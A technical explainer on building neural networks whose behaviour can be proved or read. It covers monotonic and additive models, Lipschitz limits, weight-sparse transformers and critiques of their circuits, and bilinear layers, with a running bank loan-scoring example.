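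*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that networks built with the simplest recipe, non-negative weights and the usual activation functions, can fit only convex functions. These may get steeper but never level off, so the bank's network couldn't learn that income above $200,000 makes little difference. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that layers can approximate any monotonic function if they alternate between activations that are flat on the left, like ReLU, and activations that are flat on the right, like its mirror image, −ReLU(−z). For instance, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1.

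Training needn't be difficult either. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use networks in which each connection has its own learned curve. They write the curves' coefficients in terms of exponentials, which are always positive, so ordinary training can't break the monotonicity constraint, whereas a penalty for violations only makes them less likely. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes both approaches and reports that a credit bureau has patented monotonic networks for credit-risk indicators.

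A monotonic network will lose accuracy if the rule is false, for example if some very high stated incomes are signs of fraud. If the rule is true, it can help on cases missing from the training data. Physicists use monotonic networks this way in the LHCb experiment at CERN, where software has to choose in real time which particle collisions to record. The software cuts the data from 4 terabytes to 10 gigabytes per second and permanently discards the rest.

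*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two small networks for detecting decays of particles that contain a beauty quark. Each has four hidden layers with 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons. One network has nine inputs, and raising any of four of these inputs, including several measures of momentum, can't lower its score. Both networks also have a Lipschitz limit, so small measurement errors can't change the score much.

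The researchers tested this network on a simulated decay that wasn't in its training data. It kept more of the particles that had travelled unusually far than an unconstrained network of the same size did, and about as many of the others, so the constraints did not visibly reduce performance in this test. The share that the constrained network kept fell slightly at the greatest distances, where the inputs without a monotonic constraint could look more like background. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the networks also outperform LHCb's earlier decision trees.

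Monotonicity can also support proofs about a whole sequence of events, which the aircraft proofs in the previous section didn't cover. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider systems such as road networks, where more cars now can't lead to fewer cars later. They train a monotonic network to give low values to starting states and high values to unsafe ones, then check that no step can take the system past a threshold between the two.

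Because the system and the network are both monotonic, the proof has to cover only a finite number of extreme cases. This method certified a simulated traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. But the proof assumes that the real system is monotonic, and that any state with larger values than an unsafe state is also unsafe.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

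f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

In a neural additive model, each of these functions is a small network with a single input, so a reviewer can plot it as a curve. *dnamite* (2025), which presents a software package for these models, points out that the curve shows the input's exact contribution to the score. Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate a model doesn't apply here, because the curves show the functions the model itself computes.

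Many proofs then become simple. The reviewer can check the bank's rule about income by looking at whether the income curve ever falls, and can find the lowest score over a range of applicants by adding the lowest point of each curve in that range to β₀. If β₀ is 2 and the lowest points for income, age and debt are −1, 0.2 and −0.5, no applicant in the range scores below 0.7, so the bank accepts them all. The graph of a small ReLU network with one input is made of straight segments, so the reviewer can find its exact minimum by checking the ends and the bends.

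The weakness of additive models is that they can't represent interactions. For two inputs that are either 0 or 1, every additive model satisfies

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0)

because both sides contain the same terms. The AND of two inputs breaks this rule, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. In the bank's model, an extra $10,000 of debt takes the same amount off the score whether the applicant earns $30,000 or $300,000.

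A common remedy is to add functions of two inputs, which a reviewer can view as heat maps. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that D inputs have D(D − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 190 for 20 inputs and 4,950 for 100. Each input can then appear in many terms, so the reviewer can no longer check the effect of income by looking at one curve. Functions of two inputs also can't capture every interaction among three inputs, such as the AND of all three.

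The accuracy lost this way depends on how much the interactions matter, and a builder can measure it by comparing the model with an unconstrained network trained on the same data. The curves can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If age and years of employment rise together, two models with similar predictions may divide the effect differently between the two inputs. A curve for postcode shows how postcode changes the score, but not whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

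### Matching the structure to the property

| Property to prove | Suitable structure | What the reviewer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general property of a small network | Stable neurons and few nonzero weights | Runs a verifier | The verifier may time out |
| Small changes to every input value don't alter the decision | Certified training | Runs a verifier on each input | Large loss of accuracy |
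| No change within a given straight-line distance alters the decision | 1-Lipschitz layers | Runs the network once and checks L | The decision may be stable but wrong |
| Raising an input never lowers the output | Monotonic network | Checks the signs of the weights | The rule may be false |
| The output stays within limits over a range of inputs | Monotonic or additive network | Evaluates two corners, or adds up the extremes of the curves | Some inputs have no fixed direction, or they interact |
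| One input's effect stays within limits | Additive model | Reads one curve | No interactions |

None of these structures yet yields proofs about the behaviour of a general language model. Monotonicity needs inputs with a meaningful order, such as income, and tokens have no such order. An additive model would miss most of a text's meaning, because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. Certified training already reduces accuracy a lot on small photos, and applying it to a language model would also require a precise statement of what the model must never do.

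Lipschitz limits are the closest to being usable, but standard attention has no such limit because it multiplies its inputs by weights computed from those same inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modified attention and trained language models with up to 145 million parameters under enforced limits. With a limit below 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a limit of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

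The model's activations stayed small, so its real sensitivity is probably far lower than that limit, and tighter calculations might show this. Even then, closeness between texts is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Brau and colleagues mention guarantees for text classifiers in which distance is the number of edits. Deleting "not" from an instruction is a single edit, but a safe model should change its answer in response.

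## Training a network with most weights set to zero

Xiao and colleagues set a digit classifier's smallest weights to zero to make proofs faster. Setting a much larger share of weights to zero can also make a language model easier to interpret. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes transformers with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. At that sparsity, a neuron in the MLP block of width 4,096 from the first section would have about four nonzero input weights and four nonzero output weights. The block's 275 billion routes from inputs to outputs would shrink to about 275,000.

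With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over hundreds of neurons. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the method's big advantage is the absence of interference weights. A dense layer can keep useless connections without giving up useful ones. Here the number of nonzero weights is fixed, so each useless connection takes the place of a useful one, and training favors replacing it.

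### The training procedure

The OpenAI team started from an ordinary transformer similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048, and trained it to predict Python code. The procedure is simple:

1. Begin with every weight nonzero and take a normal training step with AdamW, a variant of Adam.
2. In each table of weights, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every table keeps the same share, including the one that turns tokens into vectors.
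3. Repeat, lowering the share steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target. For the largest and sparsest models, the team took 80% of training to get there.
4. Train at the target share until the end.

Suppose a table's four weights are 0.8, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.03 after a training step, and the current share of weights to keep is half. The procedure keeps 0.8 and −0.5, which have the largest absolute values, and sets the other two to zero. The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one can return if a later step makes it larger in absolute value than one of the kept weights.

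The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has to rise as more weights are set to zero. The team multiplied it by one over the square root of the fraction of weights left nonzero, which makes it about 32 times larger when that fraction is 1 in 1,000. Without this change, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights brought no benefit. They also kept at least four nonzero weights per neuron so that fewer neurons would stop working. They aren't sure they would do this again, because it made predictions slightly worse and may preserve useless neurons.

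The network's activations are also mildly sparse. At several points in each block, the network keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

One part of the model stays dense on purpose. It is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all, which raises or lowers the score of each possible next token according to the current one. Anyone can read such a table directly, and it saves the sparse weights from having to memorize which tokens tend to follow which. (People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, because each token uses only some of their weights, but nearly all of those weights are nonzero.)

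### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, the team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must add to a variable with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with "+=" if it was defined as a string.

The team then looked for the smallest circuit that can do each task. They define a circuit as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit is a single neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one, which makes three nodes and two edges.

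Every node gets a switch, called a mask, which is on if a learned number is positive. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimize

task loss + λ × number of nodes switched on

where λ sets how heavily size counts. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the team used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. When a node is off, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The switches are the same for every prompt and every token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task. Finally, the team adjusts the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

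Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged performance on the task.

However, the comparison counts edges, which favors the sparse model by definition. A dense circuit with 20 input coordinates and 20 neurons has 400 edges between them, while a sparse circuit with the same number of nodes might have 30. A reader has fewer connections to explain in the sparse circuit, but that doesn't show that the sparse model uses 16 times fewer nodes.

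If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, and training has more freedom in where to put them. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

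### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest example is the quotation-mark task, which the model solves with 12 nodes and 9 edges. An MLP block in the first layer contains two neurons that respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects any quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two.

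An attention head in a later layer brings this information to the end of the string. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies an average of those tokens' values to the current token, weighted toward the best matches. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value.

Suppose the match is 10 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 99 other tokens. The weights are proportional to e raised to the match, so the opening mark gets 22,026/22,125 of the total weight, or 99.6%. The final token therefore receives almost exactly the opening mark's type, positive or negative, and this determines which closing mark scores higher.

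The researchers also tested parts of this description on ordinary code. In the description, the query is the same at every token. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the head's output, so the simplification is good but not perfect.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of these neurons and channels respond only to what the description covers, even on ordinary code, but others have further uses. Reading the circuit shows a reviewer how the model closes strings, but not what the other 32 connections do.

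### Predicting failures from a bracket counter

In a harder task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention channel is active on every opening bracket. Its head gives all earlier tokens nearly equal weight, so it computes an average:

depth signal ≈ number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens so far

A second head compares this signal with a threshold and favours two closing brackets if the signal is above it.

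The model averages open brackets over the tokens so far instead of counting them, and the researchers realized that this should cause errors in two situations. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list gives 0.1 and a nested list gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with only one bracket. If a comment before a flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, the average might be 2/12, or 0.17, and the model should wrongly close the list with two.

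Both predictions were correct. The full model made the same mistakes as the pruned circuit, and dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the researchers used their reading of the circuit to find failures that a test on typical lists would have missed. Sharkey and colleagues ask that explanations make this kind of prediction.

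This circuit is much less tidy than the first. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. The researchers also merged some parts that seemed redundant, which they warn can hide superposition. They analyzed three circuits this way, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time.

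They think the string circuit could probably be traced without examples of the task, but that the bracket circuit probably couldn't. To find a circuit like the bracket one, a reviewer would need to know which behaviour to look for, and the most worrying behaviours may be ones nobody has thought of.

### Drori's critique of the circuits

Pruning can also produce a small circuit that the full network doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows project, repeated the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of the models' weights were nonzero. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

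Drori mostly reproduced the main result, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he found four signs that they don't match what the full model computes.

The first came from a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which Drori made the correct next word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No sensible model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes, but the difference is too small to be reassuring.

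Second, a circuit could leave out an essential step. In the full model, one attention head attends to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. The pruned version of that head gives every token equal weight. It still works because pruning kept only values that are close to zero on every token except names.

Some nodes also behaved differently in the pruned model than in the full model. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another classified sentences as questions only after pruning. Labels based on these nodes' activity in the pruned model would therefore be wrong for the full model.

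The fourth sign concerns new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so two rules give the right pronoun: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second's. The rules disagree when the names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly use the first rule.

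Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, which means they had only the second rule. Others behaved quite differently, although only the seed had changed. A reviewer who pruned once could have found a circuit that met the target and still reported the wrong rule.

### How pruning can mislead, and what the critique covers

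A few weak nodes in a pruned model can do what took many nodes in the full model, partly because pruning changes how the model scales its activations. Before producing its scores, a transformer normalizes the residual stream vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing most nodes makes this vector smaller. If its length shrinks from 10 to 1, a contribution of 0.1 towards the right answer counts ten times as much.

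When Drori kept the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Their answers on same-gender sentences improved in a larger model but worsened in a smaller one, which surprised him.

A commenter who works on decomposing weights into parts suggested a more general cause. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove a set of important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposed testing a circuit with an adversarial search for the subset of discarded nodes whose removal, with the rest left in place, raises the loss most. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation should fail this test. The search needs limits, or it can break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.

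Drori also cites earlier work in which similar pruning did well on image tasks even in networks with random weights. Another commenter compared this to searching a pile of randomly shaped metal until one finds a usable screw, which wouldn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. This seems right, but a reviewer looking at a circuit produced by pruning doesn't yet know whether the network learned that circuit or the search found it by chance.

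Drori thinks the pruning algorithm is at fault, and that his results are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. He also switched off nodes by setting them to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight he thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. A third commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

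This criticism probably applies to some of OpenAI's circuits more than others. The bracket counter predicted mistakes by the full model, which a circuit that was only an artifact of pruning would be unlikely to do. The 16-fold difference in size lacks such support because it depends entirely on pruning. Drori suggests fixing the algorithm and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits, which seems necessary before relying on the 16-fold figure.

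The problem also occurs in models larger than his. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to write steps of formal logic proofs, with 0% to 90% of the weights set to zero. They found that circuits from dense and 75%-sparse models shared few connections, sometimes not many more than expected by chance. The circuits shared far more of their attention heads, but this overlap dropped sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random instead of by a fixed rule. Reviewers should therefore ask how a developer extracted a circuit, and whether a different random seed would have produced the same one.

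### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can study a sparse model without pruning it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight from the full model, look at where the model's predictions change, and try to describe those places with a short rule. Because the rest of the model stays in place, there is no large set of removed nodes whose effects could cancel each other.

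For each weight, they collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change and show them, with some surrounding text, to a language model. It writes up to 100 rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers let the weight work only where the rule holds and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

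L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule holds. A second number, called the inverse, comes from the same formula with the weight working only where the rule does not hold. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3400, and removing a weight raises it to 2.3410. Keeping the weight active only on numbers lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it active everywhere except on numbers gives a loss of 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

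A rule must also hold for no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always holds would recover everything without explaining anything. A random rule that holds for 40% of tokens would score about 0.4, so this limit keeps random rules well below the threshold.

Finally, the researchers test the best rule on ten new pieces of text. They count a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score passes and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

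| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on one new text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These rates are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP blocks. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which he trained on the same stories. The sparse model does about six times better than the dense one. The gap widens as the test becomes stricter, because many rules for dense models fitted only the text they came from. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed how the models ranked.

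The rules can show structure that a label for a whole neuron would omit. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, including separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of the model's parameters are still accounted for, because the zeros need no explanation. This is true but doesn't help a reviewer much, because the unexplained weights perform most of the computation. If 1% of the weights are nonzero and 15% of those have a rule, the unexplained weights are the other 0.85% of the parameters.

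About a quarter of the weights whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.0001 nats are robustly interpretable. Some other surviving weights have effects too small to measure, so they may hardly matter. This qualifies Leo Gao's point about interference weights, since a fixed budget of nonzero weights evidently doesn't eliminate all the nearly useless ones.

Other weights may have a clear role that these rules can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. A rule about meaning, such as "this phrase refers to a person", is hard to write as a short Python function. The true share of interpretable weights could therefore be well above 15%.

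The rules also describe only when a weight matters. For example, a rule can show that a weight affects predictions after "import", but not which predictions it changes or why. Since every test used text similar to the training data, the study doesn't show whether the rules hold on jailbreaks or other unusual inputs.

### Why sparse models cost so much

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Having few nonzero weights saves little computation because today's hardware can't take much advantage of the zeros.

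Graphics processors get most of their speed from units called Tensor Cores, which multiply tiles of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A tile of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If one in 1,000 weights is nonzero and these are scattered at random, a tile contains about 33 of them. Almost no tile is all zeros, so the chip loads and multiplies nearly all the zeros.

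The chip's other units can skip zeros, but they are about 16 times slower, so on speed alone they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. The OpenAI team found that they finished sooner only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time. Nvidia's chips also have a fast mode for tables with at least two zeros in every group of four, but it at most doubles the speed.

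A chip designed for scattered weights would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. The team concludes that models with scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Training also takes extra compute and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the procedure needs an update for every weight, including the zeros, and Adam stores two running averages for each. The model also starts fully dense and becomes sparse gradually over much of training. The team thinks better methods could reduce this overhead, and says it prioritized quick research iteration over efficient code.

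The other limit is size, because the team had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. In the post that accompanied *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says it will probably never be able to use the method to train frontier models directly. It hopes instead for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The circuits in such a model might show researchers what to look for in larger ones. The team has also begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones.

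### Attempts to lower the cost

Faster software has helped only with milder kinds of sparsity. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first program that multiplies weight matrices with about half their entries at zero faster than a modern graphics processor multiplies dense ones. The program is for running models, not training them, and a network with half its weights left still has far too many connections to analyze this way.

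In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) sped up both running and training by about 20%. Their models have sparse activations, with over 99% of MLP neurons at zero on a typical token, but dense weights.

Sparse activations may be an easier way to get readable neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only the eight most active stay on for each token. A language model described 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

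In experiments, a block with eight active neurons instead of 64 had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. But each neuron still has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so the connections between neurons can be as complicated as before. Limiting the number of active neurons makes it easier to describe when a neuron is active, but explaining why it is active is easier if most of the weights are zero.

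A third approach starts with a dense model that somebody has already trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each table of weights W with a product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B connects to a few inputs and a few outputs, so a reader can treat it much like a neuron in a sparse model. The researchers did this for all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small and then retrained the nonzero values. They compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights, which they had trained from scratch by OpenAI's method.

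| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, retrained | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The retrained model needed less than 1% as much text to match the model trained from scratch, not counting the text GPT-2 had already learned from. On two of four tasks, its circuits were about as small as the other model's. On the remaining two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely changed that model's answers, which suggests those circuits weren't producing the answers.

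This is a large saving for a builder who already has a dense model, but the result is much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. The factors have about a third as many nonzero weights as the original tables, while those models keep one weight in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also find their circuits by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average, so Drori's concerns may apply to those circuits too.

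The extra training time may not matter for small networks. If the bank's loan network trains in a minute, a network that takes a thousand times longer would train in about 17 hours. The bank could try several levels of sparsity, measure the accuracy lost at each, and give the reviewer the sparsest network that still performs well enough. Neuron 212 might then have five input weights instead of hundreds, and the reviewer could check directly whether postcode is one of the inputs.

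## Replacing the dense layer with a form whose weights can be read

A weight-sparse network uses the same formula as an ordinary network but has far fewer connections. A builder can instead keep the connections and change the formula, so that a reader can learn more about what the layer does from its trained weights. Most designs of this kind need much less extra computation than sparse weights. They vary widely in how much they help the reader understand the layer, and one early design helped less than it first seemed to.

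### Softmax Linear Units

In an ordinary MLP block, each neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete with each other. Their activation function is

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

where x is the list of the neurons' sums. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e raised to the neuron's sum. If four neurons have sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1, their activations are roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A single 4 among zeros stays close to 4, but four 1s shrink to 0.25 each. A feature spread over many neurons therefore becomes weak, which gives training a reason to put each feature in its own neuron.

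By itself, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm step after the activation function. LayerNorm subtracts the list's average from each number and divides the result by the list's spread. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

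Evaluators judged whether 60 neurons from each model were interpretable, without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading the texts that activated it most, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance.

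The LayerNorm step also weakens the original argument. Dividing every number in a list by ten doesn't change the result of LayerNorm, so LayerNorm can restore a feature that SoLU has shrunk. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before. The check was informal, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations, where they are arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model.

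They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's strongest examples show only what it does when it is highly active, and a design that makes those examples consistent may leave its weaker activations as mixed as before. A builder who tries a new activation function should therefore test neuron descriptions over the full range of activations.

### Bilinear layers

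A bilinear layer is the gated block from the first section without the Swish curve:

MLP(x) = D (Gx ⊙ Ux)

One neuron multiplies w·x by v·x, where w and v are its rows of G and U. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect these terms in a table B:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀBx, with B = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

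Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, the formula can split their total weight equally between the two matching entries of B. This makes B symmetric. For example, if w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the neuron computes

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Both rows of the table wvᵀ are (1, −1). Averaging the table with its mirror image gives B, which has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

Every symmetric table has a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, its eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue, such that

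xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue −1, so any component along the first direction raises the output, any component along the second lowers it, and the two don't interact. Because the components are squared, an input and its negative have the same effect. For example, (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both give 9.

To explain one output of the block, such as the score for the digit 5, a reader multiplies each neuron's table by that neuron's weight towards the output and adds up the results. The sum, Q, is another symmetric table with its own eigenvectors. Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves Q unchanged, so these weight symmetries no longer matter. The calculation is exact and needs no data. It doesn't work for ReLU neurons, because which of them are on depends on the input.

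The eigenvalues also give provable bounds on the block's output. If the input has length r, the output lies between r² times the smallest eigenvalue and r² times the largest. For example, x₁² − x₂² lies between −9 and 9 for inputs of length 3. Many transformers normalize the vector to a fixed length before passing it to the block, so r is known. However, the block has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, because doubling the input quadruples the output.

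A bilinear layer would make the bank's question about income easy to answer. Suppose the network has one such layer with biases, and its score is 3i − 2id − d², where i is income and d is debt, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The slope of the score with respect to income is 3 − 2d, which is never below 1, so a higher income always raises the score. With more inputs, the slope is still a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The reviewer can find its lowest value by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller.

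### What the eigenvectors show in trained networks

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with a single bilinear layer on images. For handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at different positions. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

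The weights also revealed a weakness in networks trained without added noise, where some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, the researchers used these eigenvectors to design a faint pattern that made it misread digits. The pattern was confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. Testing only ordinary digits would probably have missed this flaw.

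Language models are harder to analyze because the directions in the residual stream have no labels. Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, which need data to train, to choose which outputs to explain. In a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, they found a feature that is active on "not bad" but not on "not good". The feature depends mainly on two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66.

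For example, suppose a layer computes x₁² − x₂², and let "bad" be the direction (1, 1) and "not" the direction (1, −1). Either one alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, but their sum, (2, 0), gives 4. If "good" is (−1, −1), then "not good" is (0, −2), which gives −4. The layer therefore computes an AND that a reader can see in its weights.

The researchers say they picked this circuit because it was clear, but the estimate from the two eigenvectors had a correlation of only 0.66 with the feature's real activation. Across three models with up to 335 million parameters, a two-eigenvector estimate had a correlation above 0.75 with the real activation for most features, measured on the tokens where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained.

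The results also depend on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. Reading bilinear weights this way describes the layer exactly, but in terms of features that are approximate.

### The price of bilinear layers, and deeper stacks

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the usual SwiGLU layers. On the children's stories, a model with SwiGLU reached a loss of 1.321 nats, compared with 1.337 for a bilinear model trained on the same amount of text. The SwiGLU model needed about 6% less training to match the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the gap shrank to 0.001 nats because the bilinear layer runs faster.

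Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, compared models with about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between the two blocks. Riggs also replaced softmax in the attention blocks with a product of two attention patterns, so that nearly the whole model consists of sums and products. That model needed about 4% more data and had about 10% more parameters. Riggs estimates that its true performance is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention, since the settings came from code tuned for ordinary models.

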